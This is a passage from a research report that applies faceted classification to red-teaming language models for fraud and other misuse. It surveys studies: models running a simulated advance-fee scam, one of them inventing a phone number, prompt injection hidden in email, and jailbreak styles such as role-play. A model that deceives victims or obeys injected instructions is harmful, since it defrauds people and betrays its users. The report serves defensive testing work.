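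**Help requested.** Mai and colleagues graded answers on a scale that runs from general information through usable material to working tools. Squire's experiment shows that one more value is necessary, for cases where the model conducts the fraud itself. Ten models played a seller who offered free furniture and asked for a delivery fee in advance, and the buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 simulated conversations (61 percent).

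### The scheme

Each value needs a scope note, a short definition that tells a classifier what to include.

| Facet and principle | Value | Scope note |
|---|---|---|
| **Offender:** how the offenders are organised | One person | Acts alone, whether or not the victim knows them |
| | Informal group | Two or more people without fixed jobs |
| | Organised operation | A group with separate jobs, such as callers and managers |
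| **Target:** age of the intended victim | Under 18 | |
| | 18 to 39 | |
| | 40 to 64 | |
| | 65 or over | |
| **Pretext:** what the victim expects in return | Making money | An investment return, job, prize or grant |
| | Getting goods or a service | Includes rentals, tickets and repairs |
| | Avoiding a loss | A false debt, fine or account problem |
| | Helping a person or cause | A partner, relative, friend or charity |
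| **Channel:** how the offender reaches the victim | Private written message | Email, text, chat or letter |
| | Call | Voice or video, live or recorded |
| | Public post or page | Adverts, listings, websites and broadcasts |
| | In person | Face to face |
| **Stage:** when the offender would use the help | Preparation | Before any contact |
| | First contact | The opening approach |
| | Persuasion | After the opening approach and before any request for payment or details |
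| | Handover | Requesting and receiving money or account details |
| | Aftermath | After the handover, such as delaying a complaint |
| **Help requested:** what the model would supply | Information | Facts, advice or a plan |
| | Content | A message, image or document for the offender to use |
| | Software | A program or working website for the offender to run |
| | Direct action | The model talks to the victim or operates an account |

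The six facets give 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 3,840 cells. Beals and colleagues list ten ways for a victim to pay, from credit cards to Bitcoin, and adding these as a seventh facet would give 38,400 cells. The team can instead record payment method as a tag, which keeps the information without adding cells.

Two example requests show how the labels work. In request A, a person working alone asks for a friendly reply telling a buyer of about 70 that delivery of a free sofa, which does not exist, requires a small payment today. In request B, the manager of a fraudulent call centre asks what kinds of unpaid bill people in their fifties worry about most, so that its callers can claim one is overdue.

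| Facet | Request A | Request B |
|---|---|---|
| Offender | One person | Organised operation |
| Target | 65 or over | 40 to 64 |
| Pretext | Getting goods or a service | Avoiding a loss |
| Channel | Private written message | Call |
| Stage | Handover | Preparation |
| Help requested | Content | Information |

Request B involves no call yet, so the classifier records the channel that the offender intends to use. Real users often leave out such details. For example, a user might ask for "a message about a late parcel" without giving the victim's age or the number of offenders. The team can mark these facets "not stated", but it should not add "not stated" to the scheme as a value, because it describes the request rather than the fraud. When the team writes its own tests, it can specify all six facets.

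### Impossible combinations

Some cells can't occur. A chat model has no physical presence, so it can't take direct action in person during first contact, persuasion or handover. This rule removes 3 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 144 cells (three kinds of offender, four targets, four pretexts and three stages). It keeps the in-person cells for preparation and aftermath, because a model could research a neighbourhood before a doorstep fraud or close an account after one.

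The team should keep cells that just seem unlikely, such as an organised operation that approaches teenagers in person, because an unlikely combination may just be one that nobody has tried yet, like Foskett's drawn paperboard. Each exclusion also leaves fewer cells to test, so the team should write down the reason for it and review that reason when models gain new abilities.

### Two people and fifty requests

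A scheme is not much use for counting if only its maker can apply it, so two people should classify the same 50 requests without seeing each other's labels. If the team spreads the requests evenly, each of the five stages gets ten and each of the four channels gets twelve or thirteen. A random sample might contain mostly emails and leave the other channels nearly untested.

In Squire's study, one person labelled 100 of the conversations without seeing the automated labels, and agreed with them 92 percent of the time on the outcome and 86 percent on whether the model suspected a test. Reading every disagreement led to three new rules, including that a model counts as refusing or warning the buyer only if it stopped selling, and that the word "roleplay" in its reasoning does not show that it suspected a test. A second person then used the revised rules on 30 of the same conversations and agreed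 on all 30.

That result is encouraging but is weaker evidence than it looks. With a sample of 30, perfect agreement is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 88 percent. Agreement was also easier to reach because most of the conversations had the same outcome, and seven of them had prompted the rule changes being tested. A red team would do better to test its revised scope notes on new requests, though even perfect agreement on 50 of them would be compatible with a true rate as low as 93 percent.

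In the fraud scheme, the two classifiers would probably disagree about romance-baiting. One might label the pretext "helping a person", because of the false romance, and the other "making money", because of the investment. The scope note can settle this with a rule that classifiers record what the victim expects in return for the payment, which here is a profit. They might also disagree about a message that first mentions a delivery fee. A rule that handover begins with the first request for a specific payment would place that message in handover.

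The red team should count agreement separately for each facet, since one wrong label puts a request in the wrong cell. If most disagreements concern one facet, its values probably overlap. This exercise tests the definitions but not whether the scheme is complete, because two people can agree perfectly on a scheme that omits half the domain.

### Do these facets matter?

Experiments can help show whether the team has chosen useful facets, which the rules of division can't do. Mai and colleagues measured how much several factors changed the usefulness of a model's answers. On the scale of their statistical model, the gap was 4.82 between the most and least helpful models, 1.92 between fraud types, and just 0.35 between offender types. A team with little time might therefore reasonably drop the offender facet, which would cut the scheme to 1,280 cells. The evidence is indirect, though, because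 Mai and colleagues varied technical skill along with organisation and tested requests for information and materials, not direct action.

The target facet poses a different problem because the choice of target can affect both how often a scam succeeds and how the model behaves. Squire ran the same scam on four simulated buyers who differed in how much reassurance they needed. When the model complied, three of the buyers paid 87 to 92 percent of the time. The fourth, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person, paid only 21 percent of the time. This buyer also drew out behaviour that the others would not have needed. One model, Kimi, invented a phone number in 16 of the conversations with this buyer, who paid in all 16.

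Age bands can't capture that difference, so dividing targets by how guarded they are might work better for tests of direct action. But in tests where the offender asks for a letter or a program, the facet would often be blank because the offender seldom knows how guarded the target will be. The example therefore keeps age as the facet and records guardedness as a tag.

Mai and colleagues also found that innocent-sounding wording raised the average usefulness of answers by 0.86 points on a six-point scale. The scheme has no facet for wording because wording is a property of the test, not of the fraud. A team that filled every cell with openly criminal requests would miss much of the help with fraud that these models can be made to give.

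A facet can appear to matter only because it correlates with another. In *ScamWorld*, English-language sites deceived 25 percent of agents, compared with 15 to 22 percent for other languages. But a third of the English sites were investment scams, compared with 8 percent of those in other European languages, and the rates were close once the researchers compared scams of the same family. The study tested agents as victims, so it doesn't rule out a language facet for requests from offenders, but it does show that the team should compare similar cases across languages before adding one.

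### Two questions a flat list does not raise

Suppose a team starts with the seven fraud types of Beals and colleagues and writes several requests for each. It would probably cover the "grandparent scam", in which a caller poses as a relative in trouble, by asking a model for an opening script. It might well overlook this cell:

*One person / 65 or over / helping a person or cause / call / aftermath / direct action*

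In this case, a woman of 80 has already sent money to the fake grandson, and the offender wants a voice model to call her the next day and reassure her. This tests whether the model will keep deceiving someone who has paid and begun to have doubts, which is different from testing whether it will write a script. Real frauds sometimes involve later contact too. Beals and colleagues describe people who agree to a bogus loan and then hear from fraudsters demanding repayment.

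A second cell raises a question about the victim:

*Informal group / under 18 / avoiding a loss / public post or page / first contact / content*

Beals and colleagues give examples of false debts involving taxes, court cases, medical bills and loans, which are mostly adult worries. To write a test for this cell, the team asks what a teenager might be afraid of owing. One answer is a penalty on a gaming account, so the team tests whether a model will write a public notice announcing such penalties.

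Neither cell needed a new term. Onwubiko's *Taxonomy of Fraud based on Morphological Analysis and Attribute Listing* uses a similar technique, listing the attributes of fraud and examining their combinations, and reports finding new types, including automated fraud. New types are easy to find this way, but the scheme doesn't show which ones matter, and many of the 3,840 cells will describe frauds that no one would bother to commit.

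The scheme also has trouble when a fraudster deceives someone other than the person who loses the money. *ScamWorld* tests AI agents that visit websites on a user's behalf, and if a fake shop fools such an agent, the user loses money. The target facet records the user's age but has no place for the agent. Including the agent would require a way to record each party's role.

### Whose terms count?

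A developer, a police officer and a victim would probably divide fraud differently. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that the people in each sector should rework general harm taxonomies for themselves, because the norms of a setting help determine what counts as harm there and how serious it is. They distinguish this reworking from translation, in which specialists map general terms onto a local setting.

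Their example is education. A general taxonomy has a category for misinformation, defined by the false beliefs it causes. They argue that in a school, false information can also weaken the relationship between pupils and teachers, and that teachers may take the blame for poor results that an AI system caused. They rename the category "accuracy, authenticity and treatment harms" and list these effects under it.

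The argument seems right about fraud. An online marketplace would want to divide "getting goods or a service" much more finely, separating fake sellers from fake buyers, while a dating app would want finer divisions within "helping a person or cause". But Kennedy and Vargas Campos wrote the education example themselves and call it only one plausible result. They do not test whether a taxonomy reworked by teachers would reveal more harms than one written by specialists. They also acknowledge that the process takes time and money, and that communities with bad experiences of research may not want to take part.

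Letting the marketplace and the dating app each choose their own facets also makes their coverage impossible to compare. One compromise is to share the facets and broad values but let each deployment subdivide the values. The marketplace could then report its results on the shared 3,840 cells as well as on its own finer ones. Beals and colleagues do something similar. Their upper levels are meant to be complete, while the lower ones have "other" categories for new frauds.

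Building a taxonomy with wider participation can take hundreds of hours, as it did for Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*. More than 25 volunteers answered an open call and worked from a collection of over 1,500 incidents and issues. They consulted outside experts, then made more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents over nine rounds, revising definitions where annotators disagreed. The resulting taxonomy had nine types of harm and 69 subcategories, but at publication nobody outside the working group had tested it.

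The group also allowed its specific harms to overlap and let annotators attach as many as they liked to one incident. To count cells, a red team would have to turn those harms into mutually exclusive values, which might lose distinctions the volunteers cared about.

Khan and Prithula's 2026 taxonomy is broader, with more than 66 types of harm in eleven categories and a separate list of victims that runs from living people and organisations to ecosystems and public trust. It also describes each category's reversibility and duration. Khan and Prithula suggest using the harm categories as a checklist, starting with a harm in a particular setting and going through the other categories to see what has been overlooked. For a romance scam, this brings up psychological harm, social isolation and broken trust, none of which has a value in the fraud scheme.

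Reversibility is harder to use. It would make a poor facet because a tester can't tell from a request whether the victim would get the money back. A team could instead use it to decide which cells to test first, but Khan and Prithula's published ranking is too coarse for that. They rank financial and occupational harm as the most reversible of their eleven categories, because compensation, insurance or a new job can often repair it. An 80-year-old who sent a scammer their savings in cash may have none of these remedies. A developer who used the ranking to compare domains would put fraud near the bottom of the list, and the people most likely to object are the victims, who had no part in making the ranking.

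*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) concludes from its own catalogue that there is no obvious best way to sort risks, and that a complete list matters more than its arrangement. That is probably true for a checklist, but a red team that reports coverage has less freedom in how it sorts risks, because the arrangement determines how many cells there are and which differences between victims count.

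## How can a scheme record who does what to whom?

A scheme that records only the values "employee, manager, threat" gives the same label to a manager who threatens to sack an employee for reporting an accident and an employee who threatens to hurt a manager. A model might help with one but not the other, so a red team needs to test both. To separate them, the scheme also has to record roles, the parts that entities play in an event, such as offender, victim or instrument.

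Leaving out roles can distort a coverage figure. Suppose a team tests threats between employees, managers, customers, suppliers and journalists. These five groups form ten pairs, and a threat can go either way within each pair, which makes 20 combinations. If the team tests one direction of every pair, it has tested half of the combinations, but its coverage would be 100 percent under a scheme without roles.

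The fraud scheme avoids the simplest form of this error because two of its facets, offender and target, are roles. But it does not separate the person deceived from the person who loses money, so it had no place for an AI shopping agent.

### What a thing is and what part it plays

*Roles and Relations* defines an entity as something considered by itself, and a role as something considered in relation to something else. Whether something is an entity or a role depends on the scheme. "Manager" is a role within a company, but in a scheme for threats it is a kind of person, who may have the role of making the threat or receiving it.

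Ranganathan's facets mixed what a term is with its function in a subject heading. According to Hudon, the information scientist Maniez argued that this happened in two steps. Ranganathan first sorted terms into his five categories by what they were. He then wrote a formula for each discipline that fixed how the categories combine in a subject heading. The formula also gave each category a function in the heading, so a term's nature determined its function.

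This causes trouble when the same thing has different functions. Hudon gives an example from law. The same accident could be the central issue in a case about who was responsible for it, and part of the background in a case about whether an employer unfairly punished a worker whom it had delayed.

Later classifiers relied heavily on function. Most of the Classification Research Group's thirteen categories describe a term's function, and some make sense only in relation to another category. An agent, for example, has to be the agent of some operation. Italy's national subject index, the Nuovo Soggettario, went further by putting the meanings of terms in a thesaurus and using a separate list of roles for what a term does in a particular heading. A red team could do the same with one list of parties (a bank, a relative, a teenager, an AI agent) and another of roles, so that any party can fill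 any role.

### Facets without connections

The lack of links between facets, which Kwasnik objected to, is partly deliberate. Choosing a value in one facet is not supposed to affect the choices in the others, so that classifiers can combine values freely.

When indexers tried to automate their work, they found out how much confusion this can cause. *PRECIS I* (Dionne, 1975) describes an early attempt at the British National Bibliography, which catalogues new British publications. The subject "Mines: Accounting" was clear in either order, but "Women: Mass production" was ambiguous, and more absurd when reversed. *From PRECIS to precis* (Dykstra) gives a similar example from searching. A search for documents about teachers as agents should find "Evaluation of students by teachers" but not "Evaluation of teachers by students", though the two headings contain the same main words.

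Researchers have tried labelling the links between terms, labelling the terms themselves, and giving each kind of event its own set of named roles.

### Farradane's relations

Jason Farradane, a British information scientist, labelled the links between terms. *A Test of Relational Indexing Integrity* (Farradane and Gulutzan, 1977) lists nine relations, which Farradane derived from a theory of how people think. The theory has three stages in associating two ideas and three in telling them apart, and each relation pairs one stage of each kind.

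| Relation | What it expresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrence | Two things merely occur together | Chemistry, dictionary |
| Self-activity | A thing acts, but not on anything else | Bird, migrating |
| Association | A fixed mental link, or the agent of a process | Etching, acid |
| Equivalence | One thing serves as another | Leaves, manure |
| Dimensional | Position, time or state | Building, London |
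| Appurtenance | A kind, part or fixed property | Bicycle, wheel |
| Distinctness | An imitation or substitute | Pearl, synthetic pearl |
| Action | The second term acts on the first | Anvil, striking |
| Functional dependence | The first term produces the second | Author, book |

Farradane wrote action as "/-" and association as "/;", so "anvil /- striking /; hammer" means that a hammer strikes an anvil. The thing acted on comes first, so "employee /- threatening /; manager" means that a manager threatens an employee, and "manager /- threatening /; employee" means that an employee threatens a manager.

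To check whether this coding distorted meaning, Farradane and Gulutzan wrote a program that turned the diagrams back into English sentences. They concluded that the essential meaning survived. The test was fairly lenient, because Farradane was checking his own system and the indexer could supply a different preposition wherever the program's standard one sounded clumsy. In two earlier trials, with about 1,000 abstracts on sugar technology and 3,000 on metals, most of the errors came from the people indexing or searching. A red team using these relations would probably have the same problem, since its testers would have to choose among nine kinds of link for every pair of terms.

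The association relation does not distinguish a user from a tool, which is a weakness when recording AI misuse. It links "striking" to the hammer, but by Farradane's definition it would also link it to the person holding the hammer. If a fraudster uses a language model to deceive someone, the fraudster and the model would have the same link to "deceiving", so the diagram would not show which of them was using the other.

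### Austin's role operators

Dionne recounts how Derek Austin, another member of the Classification Research Group, reworked Farradane's symbols into labels for the terms themselves. The result was PRECIS, the Preserved Context Index System, which the British National Bibliography used from 1971 until the 1990s. Librarianship Studies' *PRECIS (Preserved Context Index System)* (2017) lists its role operators, of which these are the main ones:

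- 0: the location
- 1: the "key system", usually the thing acted on
- 2: the action
- 3: the performer of an action on something else

Other operators record such things as the author's viewpoint, the sample studied and the intended reader.

One of Dionne's examples is a book about the pollution of the sea by oil. With the operators above, the indexer would write "(1) marine environment (2) pollution (3) oil". Software then makes an index entry under each of the three terms and prints the other two beside it. Someone who looks up "oil" can see that the oil did the polluting.

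In *The Development of PRECIS*, Austin (1974) traced the syntax to a study of natural language. He and his colleagues also claimed that the operators correspond to features shared by all languages, which would make PRECIS suitable for indexing in several languages at once. Michell disputes this in *Does PRECIS Have Feet of Clay?* because the operators' definitions depend on grammar. Operator 1 covers the object of a transitive verb (one that takes an object) and the agent of an intransitive verb (one that doesn't). In "the mayor opened the library", the library gets operator 1 as the object. In "the library opened on Tuesday", it can get operator 1 only if "agent" just means the grammatical subject, a relation that some languages, such as Japanese, don't have.

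The difficulty also arises without translation. By these definitions, a fraud victim who "paid a fee" gets operator 3, for acting on something, while a victim who "paid" gets operator 1. Two testers could therefore label the same event differently because one of them did not mention the fee.

### Fillmore's roles and frames

The American linguist Charles Fillmore defined roles by meaning instead. Michell illustrates this with the sentence "John opened the door with the key". John is the agent, the living being who starts the action. The key is the instrument, and the door has the "objective" role because the action affects it most directly. These roles stay the same in "the key opened the door" and "the door was opened by John", although each sentence has a different subject.

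A language model that talks a victim into paying does not fit these definitions neatly. It isn't alive, so it cannot be an agent in Fillmore's sense, but "instrument" seems too weak for something that selects its own replies. A red team would need its own rule, such as counting the model as an instrument when a person sends what the model wrote, and as an agent when the model deals with the victim directly. The fraud scheme already separates these cases as "content" and "direct action".

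Michell thought the main problem in using roles was finding a well-defined, workable set. Fillmore's later theory of semantic frames, which Hudon describes as an extension of his work on roles, makes this easier by giving each kind of event its own roles. The frame for a sale has a buyer, a seller, goods and money. In both "Ann sold the car to Ben" and "Ben bought the car from Ann", Ann is the seller, Ben is the buyer and the car is the goods.

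Suppose a fraudster asks a model for a telephone script in which the caller poses as a bank employee and persuades a customer to move their savings. In the reversed request, the caller poses as the customer and persuades a bank employee to move the savings. The table encodes the main parts of both requests, using a frame made up for this example. In the Farradane row, "/)" is the distinctness relation, which suits an impostor because it covers imitations.

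| Form | Caller poses as a bank employee | Caller poses as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Values without roles | Bank employee, customer, savings, call | Bank employee, customer, savings, call |
| Farradane's relations | Customer /- deceiving /; fraudster; bank employee /) fraudster | Bank employee /- deceiving /; fraudster; customer /) fraudster |
| PRECIS | (1) customers (2) deception (3) fraudsters | (1) bank employees (2) deception (3) fraudsters |
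| Frame | Deceiver: fraudster; claimed identity: bank employee; deceived: customer; loser: customer | Deceiver: fraudster; claimed identity: customer; deceived: bank employee; loser: customer |

The reversed request is outside the fraud scheme's domain, which covers only people who lose money or account details because somebody deceives *them*. A tester could not see this from a label without roles.

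The frame is the most useful form for a red team because it has separate places for the deceived party and the party who bears the loss. When a fake shop fools an AI shopping agent, the agent goes in one place and its user in the other. Separating them requires more tests, however. The team could add a facet for who is deceived, with three values: the target, another person acting for the target, and an AI agent acting for the target. That would increase the fraud scheme from 3,840 cells to 11,520, and the team would have to widen its definition of the domain to include deception of people or agents acting for the target.

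### Microsoft's description of an attack

Red teams already use frames of a sort. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the one that Microsoft's AI red team developed, an ontology (a set of concepts and the relations between them). Its five main components are the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques used, the weakness that lets the attack work, and the impact.

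In their introductory example, a scammer emails hidden instructions to a user whose assistant summarises emails. When the assistant processes the message, it follows the instructions and shows the user a harmful link. In another case, from an actual operation, the team connected a language model to speech software to find out whether it could run a scam by voice.

| Component | Email assistant | Voice scam |
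|---|---|---|
| System | An assistant that reads and summarises email | An advanced language model |
| Actor | A scammer | A scammer |
| Technique | Hiding instructions in an email | Assuring the model that nobody would be harmed |
| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with data | Too little safety training |
| Impact | Stolen data or malicious software | Financial loss or identity theft |

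The two attacks would look similar in a plain list because both involve a scammer, a model and a victim, but these are connected differently. In the voice scam, the scammer instructs the model and the victim is somebody else. In the email attack, the victim is the person using the assistant, and the scammer never has access to the assistant. A team that tested only harmful requests from users would miss the email attack, because the user asked only for a summary.

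In Microsoft's ontology, the actor can also be an ordinary user with no bad intentions, so the ontology can describe accidents as well as attacks. But it has no component for the victim, who appears only in the description of the impact. If a hidden instruction made the assistant send a fraudulent message to the user's mother, the system, actor, technique and weakness could all be the same as before, and only the description of the impact would show that the victim was a different person.

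The ontology would also need changes before a team could count cells with it. A single attack may combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts, but a cell takes only one value from each facet. Weakness is also a poor facet because testers often don't know what the weakness is until an attack has worked. Impact is easier to choose in advance, and Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with possible impacts and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause them.

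### Graphs of false claims

A team can also extract relations from existing documents. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025) did this in *Anecdoctoring* for disinformation in the United States and India. They collected 9,815 articles from 2022 to 2024 in which fact-checkers examined a claim and did not find it true. The articles were in English and Spanish for the United States, and in English and Hindi for India.

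Software grouped the claims into 501 clusters, each representing a broader story, and left out isolated claims. For each cluster, GPT-4o built a knowledge graph, a network in which the points are people, places, organisations or products and the lines are relations between them. One graph, made from 20 claims, linked the COVID-19 vaccine at its centre to the celebrities whose deaths the claims blamed on it.

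The relations matter because a fact-check mentions the same entities as the false claim it refutes, as in "the vaccine did not kill the singer" and "the vaccine killed the singer." Cuevas and colleagues found that a model given plain examples of fact-checks may write the correction instead of the falsehood, and they used the graphs partly to prevent this.

They gave each graph to an attacking model, which wrote instructions for a misleading tweet. They then sent these instructions to four target models. For comparison, they repeated the test with single claims and with all the claims in a cluster but no graph. Another model judged the results.

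| Target model | Single claims | Clustered claims | Clusters with graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 86.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.0% | 90.9% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.0% | 70.3% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 26.7% | 30.6% |
| Average | 60.1% | 68.5% | 74.0% |

On average, grouping the claims raised the success rate by about eight points, and adding the graphs raised it by another five to six. Against the smallest model, though, single claims worked best. The figures for GPT-4o may be too high because it also wrote the attacks, so the prompts had already passed its safeguards once. However, the rates changed little when a Llama model wrote the attacks instead. People who checked a sample of 200 results agreed closely with the automated judge on the American material but less closely on the Indian material, mainly because one reviewer was much more cautious than the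 others.

Cuevas and colleagues treat the graphs' effect on success rates as minor and emphasize what testers can learn from them. The five people who appeared most often in the American graphs were all different from the top five in the Indian graphs, but each country's list was similar across languages. Translating an American test set into Hindi would therefore miss most of the people who feature in Indian disinformation. The models sometimes refused claims about foreign wars in the American tests, while most refusals in the Indian tests concerned religious conflict or prominent politicians.

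Such graphs are a good source of values with literary warrant for a facet scheme, and show which roles those values fill. A team could see, for instance, whether a religious minority usually appears as the supposed culprit or the supposed victim, and test the opposite arrangement as well. But the graphs contain only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine. There were 646 Spanish-language articles, compared with over 2,600 for each of the other groups, so the Spanish graphs probably have more gaps.

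### When the harm depends on who is asking

Besides the people and systems in an event, the person making the request has a role, and sometimes the harm depends on it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the data company Scale deals with this in cybersecurity. Its example is a port scanner, a program that finds the open entry points on a network. A security team scans its own network to close those points, while a criminal scans the same network to get in through them. Both may ask a model for help in the same words.

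Nobody can fill in a facet for the asker's role, with the values "defender" and "attacker", from the text of the request. Suppose that 98 of every 100 people who ask how to scan a network are defenders. The text changes those odds only if one group is more likely than the other to write it. Otherwise, a reader should still put the chance of an attacker at 2 percent. Adding "I am a penetration tester" (someone whom companies pay to attack their systems) is weak evidence at best, because an attacker can type that too.

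The facet would also inflate coverage. A team could count one request twice, once as a defender's and once as an attacker's, although the model received identical text both times and could not treat the two cells differently.

Scale's testers classify the intent that a request reveals, ignoring claimed professions and fictional settings. They score intent before reading the reply, because a dangerous answer can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm, and combine the two scores. A reply that provides a working scanner is rated medium if the user asked to check their own code, but critical if the user named a target.

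This works better as a facet, because two testers can read the same request and compare their labels. It still doesn't establish the asker's role, since an attacker can describe somebody else's code as their own. That requires evidence from outside the request, such as a verified account or proof that the user controls the network. If a product has such evidence, its testers could reasonably include the asker's role as a facet, because the model's input would then differ between cells.

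In September 2026 Scale tested six models with 1,849 prompts covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. The most permissive model, which anyone can download, gave violating replies to 44 percent of the prompts. All the closed models from leading developers stayed below 16 percent, the best two below 1 percent. These rates do not show how often the models refuse requests from defenders, and a model that refused everything would score zero. Oathout and colleagues also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so they write four versions of the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises.

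Similarly, a bank's trainer and a criminal might both ask for a sample phishing email. The fraud scheme's offender facet would be wrong for the trainer, who isn't an offender. The team can still specify an offender when it writes the test, but if the request doesn't mention one, the result applies equally to the trainer.

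## Which red-teaming methods already vary several dimensions at once, and what did they find?

No published study appears to apply library facet analysis by name to red teaming. The nearest match is *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025), which cites Kwasnik and presents a "hierarchical faceted taxonomy" with facets such as the target of the abuse. But it classifies existing posts and doesn't test how a model responds.

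Several red-teaming methods use part of faceted classification without calling it that. Their designers choose two or more dimensions, list values for each, and combine the values to make tests. They mostly took the approach from software testing or evolutionary search, so their lists don't always follow the rules of division.

### Early versions: a grid, a set of instructions and a tree

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) crosses ten risk categories, such as self-harm or fraud and scams, with ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. The program keeps one prompt in each of the 100 resulting cells. It picks a stored prompt and a different cell, favouring cells where attacks have been weak, and a language model rewrites the prompt to suit that cell. The new prompt replaces the cell's current one if it draws a more harmful reply.

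After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92 percent of the stored prompts successful against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98 percent against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Unusually, this success rate also measures breadth, because each cell holds one prompt. About 92 of the 100 combinations had a working attack against the Llama models. GPT-4 assessed only whether a reply was unsafe in general, so a prompt stored under fraud could count as successful if it produced an insult. A second judge, which required the reply to fit the cell's risk category, gave similar results. No classifier checked the attack style, so a prompt counts as role play simply because the program requested it.

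The grid is still in use. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps both dimensions, and *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a version with ten risks and twelve styles to collect 800 prompts for safety training.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave combinations of parameters to people instead of a program. In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model. Each received instructions with up to five parameters: the rule to make the model break, how adversarial to be, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of their own choice and, for hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group to target, defined by race, gender or both.

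Race alone and gender alone made no significant difference to how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes, but including their combinations in the statistical analysis significantly improved its fit (p = 0.004 for hate speech and 0.016 for stereotypes). For example, the model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. A team that tested race and gender separately could have concluded that neither mattered. The detailed pattern comes from exploratory analysis of one model, but it is good evidence for testing combinations.

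Weidinger and colleagues also compared the spread of their conversations with that of two earlier red-teaming datasets, one from Anthropic and one from the DEF CON security conference, and of real conversations that users had flagged for bad behaviour. Software grouped samples from all four sources into 20 clusters by meaning. The shares below are calculated from their cluster counts.

| Dataset | Conversations | Share in its three largest clusters | Largest cluster |
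|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 3,976 | 56% | Gender and race bias |
| Anthropic | 3,767 | 52% | Help with malicious acts |
| DEF CON | 3,883 | 43% | Refusals and AI training |
| Flagged by users | 3,165 | 55% | Advice and recommendations |

By this crude measure, STAR's conversations were no more evenly spread than the others. They were concentrated in the areas specified in its instructions, while testers in the other two exercises, who had looser instructions, drifted into areas that nobody had singled out. Weidinger and colleagues therefore present STAR's main benefit as control over what gets tested.

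The comparison also suggests gaps in the red teams' coverage. One cluster, on software and image analysis, contained 426 of the flagged conversations but only 12 from the three red-teaming datasets combined. This is partly because STAR's testers couldn't upload files. But giving advice doesn't require a file, and the cluster on advice and recommendations had a similar imbalance, with 954 flagged conversations and 88 from red teams.

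Relying on human testers also limits the number of dimensions. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five because people can follow only so many instructions at once. They wanted members of the targeted group to judge the results, but could not recruit enough participants for some groups, including Asian men and non-binary people. This matching affected the scores, because members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for outsiders.

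Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, built a much larger scheme for their method, HARM. The scheme splits eight risk categories into 71 axes, then 274 buckets, then 2,255 descriptors. The method combines these with six ways of asking, such as a direct question, a false premise or a moral dilemma. A language model wrote about 128,000 questions, with the sampling adjusted to spread them evenly over the descriptors.

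GPT-3.5 then scored six open models' answers to 24,250 of the questions. Overall safety scores ranged from 57 out of 100 for Alpaca, which had no safety training, to 87 for Llama 2. The breakdown by category showed where even Llama 2 was weaker, with a score of 97 on unethical requests but 76 on environmental and social ethics. In a separate test of longer conversations, the safety scores of four of the six models fell with each of five rounds, so a scheme that covered only opening questions would have made those models look safer than they were.

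Most of HARM's scheme is a tree in which each risk category has its own branches. Only the ways of asking apply across categories. GPT-4 wrote most of the finer values by analogy with an existing list of terms about bias, so these values have weaker literary warrant than values taken from incident reports. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy may not include every malicious intention.

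### A test for every combination

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring scheme coverage. Its scheme has 14 safety categories (such as animal abuse and terrorism), six writing styles (such as slang and technical terms) and five persuasion techniques (such as citing an expert), which gives 420 combinations, or cells. GPT-3.5 wrote three prompts for each cell, 1,260 in all. In one version, it searched recent news to keep the topics current. A cell counts as covered once it has a prompt, whether or not the tested model fails, so coverage was 100 percent by design.

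Ugarte and colleagues ran the tests on seven models, along with an equal number of prompts from an existing dataset. They used GPT-3.5 to judge the replies because it had been the most accurate candidate (93 percent, against 86 percent for GPT-4) on a set of GPT-3.5's own earlier answers. Across the seven models, the tool found nearly twice as many failures as the existing dataset. The version with news search found 340 failures in Mistral, compared with 128 for the dataset, 76 compared with 34 in GPT-4o, and 71 compared with 59 in Llama 3.

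The existing dataset's sample had 90 prompts in each category, so better balance between categories can't explain the difference. The added styles and persuasion techniques might explain it, but the tool also drew on examples of prompts that had already produced unsafe answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the combinations.

Style strongly affected the number of failures for some models. In GPT-3.5, with 210 tests per style, role-play produced 116 of the 265 failures and slang produced 16. In Llama 2, role-play produced only 4 of 54 failures. The persuasion techniques differed much less, with 41 to 61 failures each in GPT-3.5, and Ugarte and colleagues found that no technique stood out overall.

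Dropping persuasion would cut the scheme from 420 cells to 84, but testers could then miss a technique that works only in combination with one style. ASTRAL's totals could hide such a technique because they average each one over every style and category, and three prompts per cell are too few to rule this out. Weidinger and colleagues found a similar interaction in STAR, where race and gender each seemed unimportant until they looked at the two together.

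Some cells may also contain prompts that don't test the harm they are meant to cover. One published generated prompt asks how communities can prevent cruelty to animals, and another asks how to discipline a child without abuse. Helpful answers to these are harmless and reveal little about whether the model would assist an abuser. A team that generates its tests automatically should therefore have someone check a sample of prompts to confirm that they belong in their assigned cells.

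### Combinations without a fixed list

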